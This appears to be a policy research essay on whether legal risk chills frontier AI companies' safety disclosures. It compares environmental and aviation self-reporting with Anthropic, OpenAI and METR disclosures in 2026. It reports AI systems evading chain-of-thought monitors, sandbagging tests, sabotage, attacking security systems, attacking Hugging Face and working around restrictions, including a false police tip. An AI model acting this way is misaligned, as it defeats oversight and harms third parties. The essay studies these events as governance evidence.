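Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied what led facilities to use the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, or if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. One weakness is that inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, which may have more violations to report.

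An earlier version of the research, *Turning Themselves In*, distinguished between two protections that states offered: immunity, which spares a company the penalty for a violation it reports, and audit privilege, which keeps a company's internal audit documents out of court. It found some evidence that immunity increased self-reporting, but none that privilege did. Privilege can still be useful, because a company may look harder for problems and fix them without telling anyone. In state data from 1989 to 2003, privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, since companies had less reason to prevent violations that they could later report without penalty.

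*Corporate self-policing and the environment* contradicts Short and Toffel on inspections, finding no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased self-reporting. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that the government had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. This choice of comparison group may explain the difference, because companies that were caught had probably been inspected more than most. If inspections do encourage self-reporting, the comparison would tend to hide the effect. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico's study, the paper found that companies mostly used the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

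Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had reported their own violations, and that these facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance. The policy may not have caused the improvement, since companies that volunteer may already have been improving. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* also found that facilities were inspected less often after disclosing violations, and raised the possibility that some disclosed for that reason. Companies would then have a reason to report minor violations so that inspectors were less likely to find serious ones.

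### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses and punishes American pilots, but it asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a reporting scheme run by the agency that could penalise them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

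A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can send NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA is not allowed to use the report in a disciplinary case, according to NASA (2021), although it can still act on other evidence, such as radar. It may then record a violation, but the pilot can use the returned strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

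This immunity applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. According to a 2017 NASA briefing, the pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must file a report within 10 days of the event or of learning about it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The immunity therefore excludes the events for which the public would most want someone held accountable.

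By September 2017, ASRS had received more than 1,485,000 reports, was receiving about 378 every working day, and had issued over 6,350 safety alerts. NASA has said it has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported.

The number of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System does not prove that the protection works. Nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make, so a rise in reports could mean more candour, more flights or more mistakes. Filing has also become easier. NASA slides show that by September 2010, 149 safety programmes at airlines and other organisations were feeding reports into the system. Pilots could also file online by then. Several people may report the same event. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation safety article, warns that the reports are not a statistically valid sample.

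Immunity is also most valuable to pilots who expect the FAA to find out about their errors anyway. An AOPA article acknowledges that pilots sometimes file to escape enforcement. A pilot whose error appeared on a controller's screen has a much stronger reason to report it within 10 days than one whose error nobody saw. Some reports may describe events the authorities already knew about, although the pilot's explanation of what went wrong can still be new.

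The FAA has offered pilots immunity and confidentiality together nationwide, so the report totals cannot show the effect of immunity alone. A better test would remove immunity for some pilots, keep it for others, and compare what each group reported. NASA's safety alerts are better evidence that the reports are useful, because they warn of hazards NASA found in the reports. But there can be more reports than staff can use. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported that NASA screened every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, because funding for this work had not risen since 1997.

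### How closely these settings resemble frontier AI

| Setting | Who discloses | Dealings with the authority | Can outsiders detect concealment? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder suits | Thousands of listed companies | Regular filings, rare suits | Usually, once earnings come out | Median settlement of $9.5 million in Billings and colleagues' sample |
| Environmental self-reporting | Thousands of facilities | Repeated inspections | Sometimes, through inspections | Average administrative fine of $17,800 per violation, and far more in court |
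| Aviation | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Continuous, through licensing | Often, through radar and colleagues | A fine or a suspended licence |
| Frontier AI | About a dozen companies with safety frameworks | Frequent but new, with several authorities | Seldom, until something goes wrong | From a $1 million fine to losing a model |

Shareholder suits are the closest match in one respect, because Google, Meta and Microsoft already face them and Anthropic has now sold shares to the public. But the finding that lawsuits encourage warnings depends on companies reporting earnings on a schedule. A company that hides a bad quarter has at most a few months before the figures come out, so silence is risky. There is no such date for a dangerous ability that a company finds in an unreleased model. The finding should apply better to incidents that outsiders notice themselves, as Hugging Face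 did when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

A chilling effect is difficult to measure because there are so few AI developers. If legal risk made each of twelve companies 6% less likely to publish a safety report, the change found in the western states, the expected loss would be less than one report, which no statistical test could distinguish from chance. The small number of companies also makes confidentiality harder to protect. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if a company reported an escaped AI model, rivals could still guess whose it was even with the company's name removed.

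Environmental regulators dealt with the same facilities for years, which let them reward honest companies with fewer inspections. AI companies also deal repeatedly with CAISI and with California's officials, but neither can promise that other authorities will be lenient. Pilots, by contrast, get protection from the agency whose punishment they have most reason to fear.

Most penalties in the environmental cases were also small enough for a company to treat as a cost of doing business, as a large AI developer could treat a $1 million fine under SB 53. Suddenly losing its best model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, is far outside the range these studies measured. A company might accept a small risk of a fine in order to be trusted but refuse the same risk of losing its main product.

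## What AI companies disclosed once their words carried legal weight

There are only about a dozen companies to study, so the best available test is to compare what each published before and after its legal risk rose. On 1 January 2026, SB 53 made large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic showed that a company could lose its best model within hours. Over this period, Anthropic withdrew its firmest promises, and both Anthropic and OpenAI left their most demanding ones out of the documents they wrote for SB 53. But both announced that they had crossed important danger thresholds.

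Neither date allows a clean comparison. Companies knew about SB 53 months before it took effect and could prepare. The June order came shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. Any of these events could have changed what companies disclosed in the second half of the year.

### Old and new wording in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The table compares version 2.2 (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

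| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", said of the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry |
| Warning the US government | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than basic protection | No equivalent promise |
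| Publishing findings | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
| Outside review | Advice from experts, with no promise to publish it | A published review whenever a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted |

The ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model. Under the old wording, an outsider with access to the company's records could have checked whether training continued before those protections were in place. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show it is safe. To prove that Anthropic broke either promise,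 someone would need to know what it believed about other companies' unreleased models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, which adds no obligation.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without comparable protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

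The dropped voluntary promise to warn the government matters more as grounds for state intervention, because such a warning could give officials a dated admission of danger. The closest promise in version 3.0 is to analyse likely routes to a biological attack and share the results with policymakers. Four months later, under threat of losing its models, Anthropic agreed in its settlement with Commerce to tell officials about significant bypasses of its safeguards.

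Anthropic promised more disclosure even as it promised less action. It said its risk reports would be "direct, candid, and informative" and would acknowledge serious dangers even if rivals' models were just as risky. A company worried about lawsuits over broken promises might make this trade, since an honest admission breaks no promise, but one worried about an emergency order would be more likely to say less about danger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable returned to the market, and kept the sections on risk reports and external review despite the order.

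### Karnofsky and the pressure to find no danger

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had spent about a year pushing for it. By Karnofsky's account, the old policy's next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought they might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

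Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky describing the result as "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky was defending a change he wanted, but his account is more believable because it is also an awkward admission about how his employer assessed danger.

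Anthropic's records show how hard those judgements had become. One threshold in its old policy, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. Its new threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, which is close to the old policy's higher level.

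Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required little new work from Anthropic, so its model's nearness to the threshold is probably not why the company moved it. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already adopted, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models. The more demanding requirements came at the higher level, and those were the ones Karnofsky wanted to remove.

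None of this shows that the law made Anthropic less candid. Karnofsky's explanation centres on flaws in the policy and the futility of pausing alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky's account is still useful evidence about how a chilling effect could work. If a company's own rule can create pressure to find no danger, a government's threat to withdraw the model could create at least as much. Karnofsky also expected honesty to become easier once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause, which can be partly checked against Anthropic's later disclosures.

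### Separate documents written for the law

SB 53's influence is much clearer in the documents companies wrote to comply with it. Anthropic published one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the act took effect. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI has also designated a separate governance framework to meet the act's requirements.

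Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.0 that it deals with SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" elsewhere because the law sets specific limits, while its own policy uses the term in the ordinary sense. This explains why the company might want two documents, but not why the legal one should promise less. The wish to avoid penalties explains both, although Anthropic has not said so.

The split has changed which promises California can most easily enforce, but it has not hidden any test results, because the public can still read the voluntary policies. A state could still try to treat a false statement in a voluntary policy as deception, but it could not assume that every departure from that policy breaks SB 53. The split could also weaken outside audits. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass it, because the company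 designed the document to be easy to follow.

### The frameworks were vague before SB 53

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks from before 2026 against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The researchers recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and possible improvements for each of the 780 scores.

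Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would have earned 75% and the median company earned 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate" or said only that they "may consider" a pause.

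These scores involve subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behaved. The benchmark, borrowed from nuclear power, is also demanding for such a young industry. But the study is a useful baseline because it found vague wording, and some unexplained weakening of earlier promises, before California could fine companies for breaking their frameworks. Later vagueness therefore can't be attributed to SB 53 without evidence that the frameworks became vaguer. The most direct way to find out would be to score later frameworks on the same criteria, but the researchers have not published a second round of scores.

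Companies also interpreted their promises loosely before the act took effect. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%, just under the limit.

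A dispute with Google in February 2026 suggests that the new law did not end this behaviour. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. It then released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google published the relevant safety document a week late.

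### OpenAI's warnings about Astra

OpenAI made the same kind of announcement before and after the two dates, so its disclosures can be compared more closely. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating, and the accusation that followed gave it a reason to wait for proof the next time.

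OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion and a few days after the evaluations behind it. This warning was no later or vaguer than the one in 2025, and it concerned a more serious danger.

OpenAI also gave dates for some of its pauses. It had stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. OpenAI restarted the main run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September. These claims are specific enough for a court or regulator to check against OpenAI's records, though readers had to take the company's word for them.

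Some of the disclosures were unflattering. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. The comparison made Astra look good, but people suing over GPT-5.6 Sol could also cite the 56% figure.

On release day, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of its main protections that most outsiders could not have found themselves. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried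 out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

SB 53's disclosure rules may have encouraged this candour, because OpenAI might have misled the public by praising its monitoring without mentioning that Astra could evade it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publicise Astra's power.

The federal government did not respond to OpenAI as it had responded to Anthropic in June. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). No public order followed, and OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after its first warning.

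In June, officials learned of a bypass from a third party when the public already had Fable, and then argued with Anthropic about withdrawing it. In August, OpenAI told officials about an unreleased model it was already holding back, so they had little to demand. The June order may have encouraged OpenAI to speak early, because it showed what could happen to a company that officials thought was resisting them. Fear of the state might therefore make companies more open with officials, whatever its effect on what they tell the public. OpenAI may also have had less to lose by the time it published its warning, because its slowdown was already known. Axios reported that staff member Michael Dalton had told a security conference earlier that week that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

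### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since 2025. These reviews offer a rare view of what the company knew as well as what it published.

In October 2025, METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, along with further non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence.

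METR was also free to criticize. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not detailed enough.

METR's access then grew. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure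 nearer 1.3 or 3.

The public saw little of the evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

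The heavy redactions came after the June order, but Anthropic may have made them for commercial reasons rather than out of legal fear. METR had seen far more than before, including details of how fast Anthropic was progressing and why. Anthropic would have had reason to hide those details from rivals even if no government could act on them. A better sign of a chilling effect would be if Anthropic removed evidence it had previously allowed METR to publish, and there is no public example of that.

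Anthropic's August risk report had a public and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

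The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered most here because Anthropic also uses a doubling to define its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The omission is the clearest documented case after June of a company being less candid in public than in private. Nothing published shows whether lawyers, competitors, the coming share sale or ordinary editing caused it.

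### Anthropic's incident report and share sale

Anthropic later reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

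Fortune and The Business Times reported that one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's disclosure was specific and unflattering, but not prompt. The delay includes the time before anyone at the company noticed the tip, so it does not prove that Anthropic withheld anything.

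On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. That wording let it say it had met the threshold without contradicting its August statement. Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required at least protection against state-backed thieves, and perhaps a pause. The new policy made such a finding much less burdensome to report, as Karnofsky had predicted.

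But Anthropic had other strong reasons to make the announcement. Five days earlier, METR had said publicly that an earlier set of models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors could sue if its filing left out something important. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares commonly list every serious danger they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence of how open they would otherwise be.

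### Other reasons to speak

| Disclosure | Other reasons to make it | Could outsiders have found out? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra might be Critical (August) | Publicity, and a wish to keep officials' trust | Probably not so early, except through a leak |
| Astra can evade monitors (September) | SB 53's rules on publishing risk summaries and avoiding misleading statements | Only with extensive testing |
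| Claude's actions on real websites (October) | Embarrassment if a website's owner revealed them first | Yes, if an owner had traced them |
| Anthropic met its threshold (November) | Securities law and METR's findings | METR had already raised the possibility |

OpenAI's two disclosures are the strongest evidence against a general chilling effect, since outsiders were unlikely to force either one. Legal exposure did not stop one large developer from publishing serious warnings, though OpenAI might have said more if the legal risk had been lower. Anthropic's November filing is weaker evidence because the company was under pressure from both the law and an outside evaluator to disclose.

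Competition is the best explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, and a good one for the redactions in METR's assessment. It explains the separate compliance documents less well, because learning that Anthropic has promised a particular safeguard might help a prosecutor but wouldn't help a rival.

### Counting what companies did not say

Suppose a company finds ten alarming results one year and publishes six of them. The next year, it finds twenty and publishes eight. Outsiders see more disclosure, although the share published has fallen from 60% to 40%. To detect the fall, they would need to know how many results the company had found, which a less candid company would not disclose.

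California's investigation of OpenAI showed that the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it reported to the state. There is no similar figure for 2025, so nobody can tell whether that share had fallen. OpenAI may also have judged many of the undisclosed incidents too minor to publish. A subpoena can reveal what a company left out, but the state usually needs some reason for suspicion before it sends one.

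Employees may know, without an investigation, what a company's public report leaves out, and SB 53 protects those who report certain violations. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, most staff could see only summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shares final, unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff, so hundreds of people might notice if the public version left out something important. But employees who speak out may still risk their careers, and they may not realise that a vague sentence was precise in an earlier draft.

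Evaluators working inside a company can make that comparison more systematically, as METR did when it read both versions of Anthropic's August report. METR's reviews would be easier to compare over time if it also published how many important findings it saw and how many the company let it describe. But the company decides whether to invite evaluators back, and they can examine only what it shows them.

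Leaks depend less on the company's cooperation, but people tend to leak what is dramatic or useful to them, and a journalist may be unable to check a technical claim. A routine decision to make a safety report vaguer is unlikely to reach the press. Even an honest employee or a well-placed evaluator would struggle to notice a test the company chose never to run, because there would be no result to redact, report or leak.
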